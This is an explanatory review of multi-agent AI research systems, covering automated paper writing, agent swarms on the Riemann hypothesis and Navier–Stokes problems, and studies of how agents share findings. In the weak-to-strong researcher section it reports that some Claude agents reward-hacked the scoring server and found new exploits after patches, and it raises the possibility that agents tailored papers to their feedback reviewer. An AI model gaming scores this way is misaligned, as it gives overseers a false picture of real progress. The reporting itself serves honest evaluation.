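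ScientistTwo improved on the published method in 86 of the 107 cases. The average improvement was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, because a few very large gains raised the average. Nine human reviewers compared 33 of its papers with accepted papers written by people and rated the two groups equal overall. They slightly preferred ScientistTwo's experiments and the humans' methods.

ScientistTwo did its coding with Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the two rejected papers in the shadow evaluations, but its task was easier. Human authors had supplied a finished paper, working code and agreed measures of success for it to start from. It produced papers for 33 of the 38 problems, and the five failures left no papers to be graded. The company that built the system also ran the evaluation.

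Some of the checking roles were clearly useful. In an audit of whether papers matched their code, 11 of 49 failed before the team added an agent to compare the two, and all 49 passed afterwards. Another agent removed 19 invented references.

The reviewer agent's results are more mixed. On 49 of the problems, Nam and colleagues had two automated reviewers judge the papers, one that ScientistTwo used for feedback and one that it had no access to. After one round of criticism and extra experiments, both reviewers accepted many more papers. After a second round, the reviewer used for feedback accepted seven more and the other accepted two fewer. A drop of two papers could be noise, but the results would also look like this if the agents had started tailoring papers to the reviewer that gave them feedback.

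Gusev and Bernal Neira, the Purdue researchers, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about structure, eventually deciding that the structure they kept adding to their own tools was "mostly in the way". When they began building research tools in early 2026, they expected that people would supply ideas and judgement for a long time, while AI added speed and breadth. The existing systems they tried did not produce a body of meaningful results for them, and many did not transfer to their fields. They built their own, and whenever something went wrong, they assumed the tool needed more work.

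Much of what the Purdue researchers removed, however, was their own involvement, which had kept the agents waiting for directions and approval. ScientistTwo has plenty of structure, but it doesn't have to wait for a person. The Purdue researchers also kept one role from the laboratory model, since a fresh agent still had to review every result, so they gave up human supervision more than the division of labour.

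The age of the models may also explain part of the disagreement. Google DeepMind reports that early harnesses gave agents detailed instructions for planning and using tools, and that these often did not transfer to later models. A rule that stops one model from giving up too early may only slow down a later model that doesn't have that problem. When Nam and colleagues replaced Opus 4.8 with Gemini 3.8 Flash as ScientistTwo's coder, it succeeded on three of five problems, down from four. This shows that the pipeline can work with a different model, but not that a stronger model needs it.

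### What a fair test would look like

Both findings could be true. ScientistTwo worked on machine-learning problems that could be scored automatically, while the Purdue agents worked mainly on theory in optimisation and the physical sciences, without automatic scores. Human reviewers graded ScientistTwo's papers, but the earlier Purdue tools never got far enough for anyone to grade their work. The Purdue researchers also removed the workflow and the human approvals at the same time, so it is unclear which change helped.

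A controlled comparison would give every version the same problems, tools and total budget, and change one thing at a time:

| Version | What changes | What the change would measure |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | It gets the problem and an instruction to keep working | The starting point |
| One agent with a checklist | It also gets a written list of the stages | The value of the instructions |
| Fresh copies | The harness starts each stage in a new context window | The value of separate contexts and enforced stages |
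| Full team | Each stage has its own specialist and critic | The value of the roles |
| Mixed team | The critics run on another company's model | The value of a more independent check |

The graders should not know which version produced which paper, and a run that produces no paper should count as a failure. The experimenters would also need to withhold some test data from all the agents, including the critics, and to repeat each run, since one lucky idea can decide a project's result. At ScientistTwo's average cost, running all five versions once on each of 30 problems would come to about $565,000.

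Repeating the whole comparison on a newer model would be most informative. If the Purdue researchers are right that structure mainly holds agents back, the full team's lead over the single agent should shrink or reverse. If the lead persists, the roles provide a benefit that better models don't have without them.

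## Searching with many copies at once

Many copies of one model can also work on the same problem without dividing it up, in the hope that one of them finds what the others miss. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each tried something close to this on famous open problems in mathematics, Anthropic with about 60 subagents and OpenAI with about 10,000 agents.

### The chance of at least one success

If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, then *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

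If a problem is so hard that only one attempt in a thousand succeeds (*p* = 0.001), 60 attempts have about a 6% chance of solving it. Reaching a 50% chance takes 693 attempts, and with 10,000 attempts success is nearly certain.

The formula uses the number of attempts, not the number of agents, so a single agent that made 10,000 attempts in a row, starting each with an empty context window, would have the same chance of success as 10,000 agents making one attempt each. Both approaches would use the same number of tokens, but if each attempt took a day, the single agent would need about 27 years and the 10,000 agents would need one day.

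Copies of one model are also not fully independent. Suppose there is a probability *s* that the solution needs an idea that every copy will overlook or dismiss. The chance of success is then (1 − *s*) × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*), which cannot exceed 1 − *s* however many agents run. With a 30% chance of such a blind spot, the returns stop early:

| Attempts | Chance of success, no shared blind spot | Chance of success, *s* = 0.3 |
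|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6% | 4% |
| 693 | 50% | 35% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 70% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 70% |

This also affects what a laboratory should conclude when a swarm finds nothing. After 60 failures, the probability of a blind spot has risen only from 30% to 31%, so it makes sense to run more copies. After 10,000 failures, a blind spot is almost the only explanation left, and it would be better to change the model, the instructions or the question than to spend money on another 10,000 copies.

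In practice, blind spots are rarely absolute, because a language model picks each token at random from a range of likely ones. Some copy might therefore produce an idea to which the model assigns a very low probability. But if that happens once in a billion attempts, a laboratory with 10,000 agents may as well assume it will never happen.

### Sixty subagents and the Riemann zeta function

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how the prime numbers are spread out. These inputs are complex numbers, which one can picture as points on a map. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros, apart from a well-understood set of "trivial" ones, lie on a single vertical line. Computers have confirmed this for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many, so mathematicians have also tried to prove that at least some fixed share of them lies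 on the line. By 2026 they had proved this for a share of 41.6%.

Anthropic reports that Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts and reviewed one another's work. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they raised the proven share from 41.6% to 67.2%.

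The two sessions together used 31 million output tokens. Dividing that total among the subagents gives about 520,000 each, but the true average must be lower because the total includes the first session and everything the orchestrator wrote.

The 650 failures were a weaker reason to give up than they look. If each idea had a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, all 650 would fail about half the time. Anthropic also says that Sumner's messages, mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself", seem to have helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress. If every copy starts out believing that a problem is hopeless, they share a blind spot, and here a few encouraging words may have been enough to remove it.

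### What subagent E2 found

Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) presents an annotated record of E2, the subagent that made the breakthrough. On the evening of 3 August, the orchestrator proposed seven new approaches and launched subagents on four of them. E2's brief was to put an upper limit on the number of zeros off the line by counting the negative directions of a matrix, a square table of numbers. Roughly, these are the independent ways the matrix can produce a negative result. E2 was also instructed to read files that three earlier subagents had left.

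One of those subagents, R4, had found between 33 and 153 negative directions in a related calculation. Within fifty minutes, E2 had argued that R4 had studied the wrong matrix. In the right one, the number of negative directions was zero everywhere anyone could compute it, so counting them could not give a useful limit. About an hour and a half later, E2 counted positive directions instead.

The heart of its argument is short. Take a long stretch of the map and write *N* for the number of zeros in it, *a* for the number of different zeros on the line, and *b* for the number of pairs off the line, since zeros off the line always come in pairs. Each zero on the line adds at most one positive direction to the matrix. Each pair off the line also adds at most one, even though it contains two zeros. If *P* is the number of positive directions, then, leaving aside small corrections at the edges,

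- *P* ≤ *a* + *b*
- *N* ≥ *a* + 2*b*

Doubling the first line and subtracting the second gives *a* ≥ 2*P* − *N*. So a large *P* forces many zeros onto the line.

The missing estimate of *P* comes from two sums that can be calculated from the prime numbers alone, without knowing where any zero is. The matrix's diagonal entries add up to about *N*, and the squares of all its entries add up to about 4*N*/3. By a standard inequality, *P* is at least the square of the first sum divided by the second, or 3*N*/4. Therefore *a* is at least 2 × 3*N*/4 − *N* = *N*/2, so at least half the zeros are on the line.

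E2 did not trust this, so it wrote out the proof "for hostile refereeing" and ranked the ways it could be wrong, starting with the worry that the result was "too strong to be new". The orchestrator told Sumner it guessed the claim was wrong. It then launched three referee subagents, each with a different step to attack. The referees, and another subagent that rebuilt the argument from scratch, found gaps in the write-up but none that changed the result.

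The next morning Sumner typed "Push it to ⅔", and the orchestrator briefed a second subagent. This subagent started with the same two properties of the matrix but proved a new inequality that treats the zeros on the line and the pairs off it separately. The inequality gives *a* ≥ 4 × (diagonal sum) − 2*N* − (sum of squares), or 4*N* − 2*N* − 4*N*/3, which is 2*N*/3. A better choice of test functions in the published paper then raised the share from 66.7% to 67.2%.

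E2 seems to have found the central idea on its own. It worked for three hours and 34 minutes, made no web searches and sent no messages to the thirty other subagents it could have contacted. According to Anthropic's notes on the record, the files E2 read contained no argument for a fixed share of zeros on the line. But Claude wrote those notes. The record also omits the model's private reasoning, including during a silence of more than half an hour before E2's first result.

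The other agents contributed in less obvious ways. R4's mistaken conclusion gave E2 something to correct, and the orchestrator had asked in its brief whether the method could show that a fixed share of zeros lies on the line, the kind of result E2 eventually got. The referees made the claim believable enough to build on, and the second subagent raised the share from a half to two thirds. Sumner's encouragement to reach two thirds also gave the orchestrator a number to aim for.

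None of this required running 60 agents at once. E2 needed the earlier reports, a clear question and an empty context window, and one agent working through the directions in turn could have had all three. But that agent might have found it harder to discard R4's conclusion if it had reached that conclusion itself. It would also have taken longer, and nobody could have known beforehand which direction to try first.

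The run doesn't fit the success formula very well either. Its subagents worked on different directions rather than making 60 attempts at one task, and the orchestrator chose later directions after reading earlier results. This should raise *p* as the work goes on, which is a better argument for organised search than repetition alone.

Two mathematicians at Anthropic studied Claude's proof, and Claude and a member of staff translated it into Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step by computer. Two outside experts in the field, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, also examined the paper at short notice. The proof relies heavily on earlier work by human mathematicians, including a recent series of papers that Goldston co-wrote.

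The bound may already be obsolete. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, one of the Anthropic mathematicians who had checked the August proof, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. If the proof is correct, the share is 100%. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that he admits he does not yet fully understand. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) reports that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the statement in the Lean code is the Riemann hypothesis, but Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the proof.

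### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and meteorologists to forecast the weather. Freiberger (2026) explains in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* that the mathematical question is whether physically meaningful solutions always exist. A flow that starts out smooth might instead develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for an answer.

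OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a successful search by a swarm of agents. On 1 September the company's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. They had just started training a model much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the company's best released model, and they set it to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message other agents in their assigned group.

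The official Navier–Stokes problem statement has four versions. Versions A and B ask for a proof that smooth flows stay smooth, and versions C and D ask for a proof that they can break down. OpenAI gave the two possibilities to separate groups, which guarded against a bias shared by all the copies. If the model had been biased towards the view that flows stay smooth, all the copies might otherwise have spent their time trying to prove it.

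The agents first succeeded on an easier problem about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and showed that solutions of the Euler equations can break down even when no outside force pushes on the fluid. OpenAI then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result. It switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when one became available.

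People also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex to gather the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the solution had received such guidance. It contained on the order of 10,000 agents and reached its result about 88 hours after the first agents started. The proof shows that a fluid at rest can develop a singularity if a smooth outside force acts on it, which settles versions C and D. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

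Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes 10,000 "autonomous AI agents" directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. People picked the problems, split the groups, decided when to concentrate on one target, and arranged for the groups to share ideas. In the zeta run, by contrast, the orchestrator made most of those decisions.

The Navier–Stokes effort took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. With 10,000 agents, that works out as follows:

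| | Per agent, roughly |
|---|---|
| Output tokens | 13 million |
| Messages sent | 270 |
| Time between messages, over 88 hours | 20 minutes |
| Output tokens for each message | 48,000 |

These averages are rough because the totals cover every group that worked on Navier–Stokes and some agents joined late. Still, the agents seem to have worked mostly alone. For every message it sent, an agent wrote the equivalent of about 36,000 words, nearly all of it for itself. Each agent also produced, on average, more than a third as many tokens as the whole zeta project.

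OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Work on all the problems used about 300 billion output tokens, which Willison prices at $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public rates. At those rates, the Navier–Stokes share would have cost about $6.5 million, and the output tokens for the zeta result around $1,550.

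### Where the Navier–Stokes proof stands

Mathematicians mostly seem to think the proof is technically correct, but few have learned much from it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that they are struggling to read its 166 pages. James Maynard of Oxford found it "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it.

Just after the announcement, nobody had independently verified the proof and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not accepted it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the written paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to Navier–Stokes,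 but not the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The mismatch is therefore probably not fatal, but checking the code does not verify the proof in the paper.

The rumour that prompted the effort was about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They had solved the version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force, which Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* describes as a stepping stone to Navier–Stokes. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Euler proof used a quite different method from the pair's but that its Navier–Stokes proof used one similar to theirs, which is part of a dispute over credit. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release.

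In November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper of their own. They claim that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force, which would be a stronger result than OpenAI's. When Hindustan Times reported on the paper, the two had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

### The missing single agent

Neither run had a single-agent control. OpenAI did not give one agent 130 billion tokens, and Anthropic did not give one agent 31 million and the same encouragement. The results show that large groups of agents can solve hard problems, but not that a single agent with the same token budget would have failed.

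The Navier–Stokes run makes the comparison especially hard because OpenAI had a new model, improved it midway, and added thousands of agents after it already had the Euler solution. Euler had taken about 100 agents and at most 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 agent-hours for Navier–Stokes. The harder problem may have needed the larger swarm, or the same 100 agents might have solved it with the better model and another month.

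A single-agent control for Navier–Stokes would be expensive and slow, since one agent would need about a century to work 880,000 hours. The zeta problem would be cheap to test. Anthropic could give a single agent the original request and 31 million tokens, repeat this twenty times, and see how often it beats 41.6%. It could also give E2's brief and files to twenty fresh copies. If most of them found the argument, the important step was the orchestrator's choice of question, but if only one did, E2 was lucky and the number of attempts mattered. A fair repeat would need a version of the model that had not learned the published result in training.

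### The argument for diverse groups

Both companies used copies of their own model. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania argue that a group of copies is not the kind that makes great discoveries. They think that AI companies are wrong to pursue a single superintelligent system, and that deep breakthroughs are more likely to come from groups of AI agents that differ in how they think.

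They expect such groups to search more widely, because an agent with different methods can make progress where another is stuck. For example, Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images revealed constraints on the structure of DNA, and Watson and Crick had the theoretical tools to build a full model from them.

Diverse groups should also take longer to settle on a wrong answer. For decades, most researchers believed that stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, and one influential study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept working on bacteria and turned out to be right. How much agents tell one another also matters, since constant contact can make a whole group give up on a good idea too soon.

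Finally, Singer and Garzino Demo argue that a group can be both careful and bold, which is hard for an individual. A researcher in the 1890s who followed the evidence would have concluded that powered flight was hopeless. It was good that most people followed the evidence while the Wright brothers didn't.

Diversity in human groups can cause friction and misunderstandings. Singer and Garzino Demo expect AI groups to avoid the personal part of these problems and to need only a little extra computing. They seem optimistic about the computing, given how many tokens Anthropic's multi-agent research system used.

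Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to make agents differ. Agents can run on the same model with more randomness in their choice of words. They can have different instructions, so that one reasons like an economist and another like a political theorist. Or they can run on models with different training data or designs. Singer and Garzino Demo consider the last kind of difference the deepest, because a critic running on the same model as the agent it criticises has the same gaps. Yet they say different instructions can provide the benefits of diversity without a second model. Both may be true, depending on whether the missing idea is something the model doesn't know or something it knows but wouldn't normally try.

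The zeta result looks like the latter. Most of the knowledge already existed, and Claude combined results by several mathematicians in a way that nobody had published. Giving the copies different briefs and a fresh start was enough to find the combination. In OpenAI's run, assigning separate groups to opposite answers gave some of the same protection. These successes count against the view that a breakthrough needs different models, although companies are less likely to publish a swarm's failures.

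The zeta run is also a small counterexample to another of their worries, that a cautious manager agent would suppress a wild idea. The orchestrator rated E2's claim as probably wrong but still had three referees check it.

### The Hong–Page theorem

The mathematical support for diversity comes mainly from a 2004 model of group problem-solving by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In the model, 2,000 spots are arranged in a ring, each with a random value between 0 and 100. An agent searches for a high value but can see only a few spots ahead. It has three step lengths, such as 2, 7 and 11, and tries them in order. It moves whenever a step leads to a higher value and stops when none does. In a team, the next agent continues from the spot where the last one stopped.

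Hong and Page compared a team of the ten agents that did best alone with a team of ten chosen at random. The random team scored about two points higher out of 100. The best agents tended to have similar step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places, and adding another of them helped little.

They also proved a general theorem. It requires several conditions:

- An agent never moves from a better solution to a worse one.
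- No single agent finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever a search can get stuck short of the best solution, some agent in the pool can improve on it.
- One agent is better on average than all the others.

Under these conditions, if the pool and the team are both large enough, a randomly chosen team will outperform a team of the individually best agents. In the proof, a large random team almost certainly includes, for every point where some members get stuck, another agent who can help, so the team reaches the best solution. If the pool is so large that it contains many copies of each agent, the team of the best contains only copies of the single best agent, which all get stuck in the same place.

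In 2014, Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, argued that the theorem was close to trivial, because its conditions nearly guarantee the conclusion, and that it had no real bearing on human teams. She thought the simulation showed the benefit of randomness rather than diversity. Computer scientists already knew that a bit of randomness can stop a search from getting stuck.

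Singer replied to Thompson in 2019 that choosing agents at random helped because it produced a team with varied ways of searching, so diversity was still the explanation. He thought Thompson's argument failed partly because people had not been clear about what diversity means and how to measure it.

Singer's reply seems right about the simulation, but it doesn't answer the objection that the theorem is about a team of identical members, which no company would hire. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, used teams of AI agents that were close to identical, so the theorem is more relevant to swarms than to human teams.

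Unlike Hong and Page's clones, which always make the same moves on the ring, two copies of Claude can choose different words, follow different briefs and end up with different ideas. It is therefore less obvious whether copies of a language model meet the theorem's conditions.

The condition that no agent always succeeds is easy to meet, as the 650 failed ideas show. The rule against moving to a worse solution is harder to follow. On the ring, every agent can see whether a spot has a higher value, but in research an agent may think it has improved an argument when it has broken it, and other copies may agree. A test such as Lean helps with finished proofs, but not with deciding whether a half-formed idea is worth another day of work.

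A shared blind spot breaks the third condition, that somebody can always make progress. In theory, random word choice gives every idea some chance, so enough copies of one model might meet the condition. But the theorem guarantees only that some team size is large enough, and that size could be far beyond anyone's budget. Singer and Garzino Demo's claim that diverse groups can be expected to outperform experts is therefore stronger than the result Hong and Page proved.

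The success formula gives a better idea of when it is worth using different models. In the example with *p* = 0.001 and a 30% chance of a blind spot, a company could add a second model of equal ability whose blind spots are independent of the first's. With 60 attempts, the chance of success is about 4% whether one model makes them all or the two split them equally. With 10,000 attempts, splitting them raises the chance from 70% to about 91%, and still raises it to 78% if the second model is ten times less likely to succeed on each attempt. Real models share much of their training data, so the gain would be smaller, but a company running 10,000 agents has far more reason to mix models than one running 60.

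## How agents share findings and where coordination fails

Agents that search in parallel waste effort if they each explore the same dead ends. But when agents share findings, every message they read uses tokens and takes up room in their context windows.

The number of pairs of agents that could talk to each other grows much faster than the number of agents. Each of *n* agents can talk to *n* − 1 others, but this counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten agents make 45 pairs, and 10,000 make about 50 million. Fred Brooks used the same formula in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his 1975 book about software projects, to help explain why adding programmers to a late project makes it later.

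If each of 10,000 agents sends a 200-token note to all the others, every agent has about two million tokens to read, twice what fits in a one-million-token context window. If the notes go to an orchestrator instead, each agent needs only one connection, but the orchestrator still has to read two million tokens. Dividing the agents into 100 groups of 100, with one representative each, reduces the number of pairs in direct contact to about 500,000, or 1% of the original number. An idea then leaves its group only if the representative sees that it matters. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes groups, people did the representatives' job with the help of Codex.

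Token use per agent can start to rise in much smaller teams. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. Larger teams used more tokens, both in total and per agent. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the applications, so eight is not necessarily the best size.

There are four common ways to connect agents, and real systems often combine them:

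| Arrangement | What agents pass on | Who decides what to try next | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | Only a final result | Each agent for itself | Agents repeat one another's work, and nobody corrects their mistakes |
| Orchestrator | Briefs go out and summaries come back | The orchestrator | A summary omits something important, or the orchestrator has too much to read |
| Shared forum or log | Findings, failures and code, open to everyone | Each agent, after reading | Agents miss the relevant post, or all follow the same early success |
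| Self-organising teams | The shared record, plus criticism of one another's plans | The agents, through discussion | Discussion uses up the budget, or the group talks a correct minority out of its view |

### Nine researchers with a forum

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a shared forum and had them work on how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. This open problem in AI safety stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

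In the experiment, a small model labelled training examples, getting some of them wrong, and a larger model had to learn from the labels. The score was the share of the gap between the two that the training recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy if trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and correct labels would have brought the student to 80%, a student that reaches 65% scores 0.25.

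Each agent ran its own experiments in a separate computing environment. It could post findings to the forum, upload code for the others to use, and submit predictions to a server that returned a score. Nobody told the agents which steps to follow.

Two of the researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. That is a very large improvement, but the comparison favoured the agents. They probably worked several times as many hours as the two people, and they could submit as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test.

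Some agents also engaged in reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. They exploited patterns in the data and weaknesses in the scoring system. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they patched the system, the agents found new ones. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

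The agents' methods had worked very well on two small models, in a task about which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The team then tested the methods on other tasks and a larger model, and only some of the gains carried over. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on programming problems, which was still twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on programming worse. The team found no significant improvement when it tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with Anthropic's production training system.

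The agents made much more progress when the team gave each one a different starting direction. In the main run, these directions were deliberately vague, such as using tools that examine a model's inner workings or giving some of the training data more weight. In another run, nine agents started without separate directions and soon settled on a few similar ideas, although they still scored almost three times as high as the human baseline.

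Agents did worse with detailed directions than with vague ones. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, many were variations on the same approach, and others sounded sensible but failed in practice. Agents with a vague direction could drop a bad idea after a small test.

The team also tried three ways of sharing findings. Two kept findings in a remote database that agents had to query, and the third copied everything into each agent's own workspace. The third worked best because agents could browse the files and come across findings they would not have known to search for. The comparison comes from small development runs, but it suggests that a forum can fail even if every agent reliably posts to it.

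This experiment can't show how much the forum contributed, because every team had one. Wen and colleagues also didn't give a single agent 800 hours.

### When sharing makes a group settle too early

Philosophers of science have studied how communication can lead a group to the wrong conclusion. In 2007 Kevin Zollman simulated researchers choosing between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that was, unknown to them, slightly better. In each round, researchers used whichever method they currently thought best and shared the results with their neighbours in a network. Groups in which everyone saw everyone's results agreed sooner than sparsely connected groups but were more likely to agree on the old method, a finding now called the Zollman effect.

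Sharing results can lead a whole group to abandon a better method, because researchers who give up on it stop producing evidence about it. In a simplified case, ten laboratories can use an old treatment that works 50% of the time or a new one that works 51% of the time. Each tries the new treatment on 100 patients and abandons it if fewer than half recover. A laboratory that sees only its own results has a 38% chance of abandoning the better treatment, but the chance that all ten do so is only about one in 15,000. If they pool their results and decide together, there is a 25% chance that fewer than half of the 1,000 patients recover and all ten laboratories abandon it.

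If the ten laboratories were completely isolated, on average about four would abandon the better treatment and never hear that it was working elsewhere. It helps if some disagreement lasts long enough for good evidence to accumulate, and if that evidence then spreads. In 2010 Zollman showed that strong initial opinions can also prolong disagreement. But researchers who are both stubborn and poorly connected may never agree.

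In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that the effect appears only when the problem is hard, with few researchers, little data in each round and a small difference between the methods. In the example of the ten laboratories, sharing is better if the new treatment works 60% of the time. The chance that the pooled results are misleading is then practically zero, while a laboratory on its own still has about a 2% chance of giving up.

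The right amount of sharing in a swarm depends on the quality of the evidence. If agents can run thousands of quick experiments with a clear score, they can probably share everything. If each experiment takes a month and the differences between results are small, it makes sense to keep some groups apart for a while.

Anthropic's undirected agents converged quickly, possibly because they were copies of one model rather than because they shared findings early. Copies could have arrived at the same few ideas without reading each other's posts. A run with no directions and no forum would separate the two explanations, but Wen and colleagues don't report one.

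A follow-up experiment did remove the forum. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe teams of five agents, now running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour, and posted the score and code where the others could see them.

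With the forum, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on sycophancy. Without it, they closed 17.1%. Each condition was run only once, and the full system scored 29.4% in another of the team's comparisons. That is about 6 points above its score here, roughly the same difference as removing the forum made. The forum probably helped, but this is weak evidence.

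In the follow-up by Chen and colleagues, giving five agents different starting directions made no difference. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier result, because the directions were of a different kind. The first team gave its agents vague hints, while Chen and colleagues gave theirs specific ideas written by human researchers and told them to implement those ideas faithfully before trying anything else. The follow-up agents also started from a shared literature survey and ran on a newer model.

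These agents also converged, with little obvious harm to their results. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic training approach, yet their scores kept rising. For two of the ten behaviours, they switched to a different approach when it started to score better. This fits the later work on the Zollman effect, because an agent that gets a clear score every half hour can find out fairly soon that the group's favourite approach isn't the best.

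### Teams that organise themselves

AutoScientists, a system from Harvard, has no permanent orchestrator (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, 2026). The researchers usually ran it with nine agents. Three analysed results and proposed experiments, and the other six carried them out.

A run starts with a discussion in which the agents suggest directions, criticise one another's suggestions and form teams. The last agent to speak lists the members of each team, and the others follow that list. Each team keeps a queue of proposed experiments, and its experiment agents take the next one from the queue.

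All the agents can read a shared record of the best model so far, every completed experiment, and the directions that have failed. If an improvement is small enough to be due to chance, an agent repeats the experiment before the system accepts the result. When a team stops making progress, for example after ten experiments without an improvement, the agents reopen the discussion and can merge, split or replace teams.

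Gao and colleagues compared AutoScientists with Karpathy's single-agent autoresearch, running both on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They scored each system by the percentile it would have reached among human competitors on BioML-Bench, a set of 24 machine-learning tasks from biology and medicine. AutoScientists averaged 74.4 and the single agent 66.1. About five sixths of that difference comes from the nine drug-discovery tasks, where the averages were 64.5 and 46.2. The two systems tied at 97 on protein engineering.

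The team also did better on autoresearch's original task, training a small language model. The team needed 34 experiments to reach a score that took the single agent 65. When both systems started from a model that AutoScientists had already improved, the team found six further improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent found none in 100. The six exclude a new measurement of the starting model's noise, which the team also accepted as an improvement. The single agent never proposed the team's first improvement, even though it had the same list of failed directions.

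Both systems had the same amount of computing for experiments, but AutoScientists used more tokens. Whether their budgets were equal depends on which resource is scarce. A laboratory that pays for expensive graphics processors or cell cultures may be willing to use more tokens to choose its experiments well. The comparison doesn't show that nine agents plan better than one agent given the same number of planning tokens.

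Gao and colleagues then removed parts of the system and tested it on four tasks. Two were about drugs: predicting whether a drug blocks hERG, a channel that helps keep the heartbeat regular, and how strongly it binds to proteins in blood plasma. The others were predicting how cells communicate and training the small language model. Higher is better except in the last column:

| Version | hERG | Plasma binding | Cell communication | Language model |
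|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.924 | 0.9777 |
| No analysts | 0.738 | 0.813 | 0.858 | 0.9817 |
| No feedback between agents | 0.819 | 0.714 | 0.908 | 0.9814 |
| Fixed teams | 0.807 | 0.811 | 0.628 | 0.9833 |
| No feedback and no shared record | 0.853 | 0.784 | 0.435 | 0.9833 |

The full system performed best every time. This is the best evidence so far that a swarm's organisation matters as well as its size. Gao and colleagues conclude that each part deals with a different problem, but I would be more cautious about the individual parts because the table gives one value for each version and some values are odd.

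On both drug tasks, agents with neither the feedback nor the shared record did better than agents with the record but no feedback. This could be noise, or a shared record without feedback may lead agents to the same mistakes, while isolated agents make different ones.

### What goes wrong inside a team

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. They worked with six expert annotators to sort the failures into 14 types, and their collection of labelled runs grew to 1,642. The agents ran on GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and some older open models, so the failure rates are out of date. The types are still useful for working out where a team of agents broke down.

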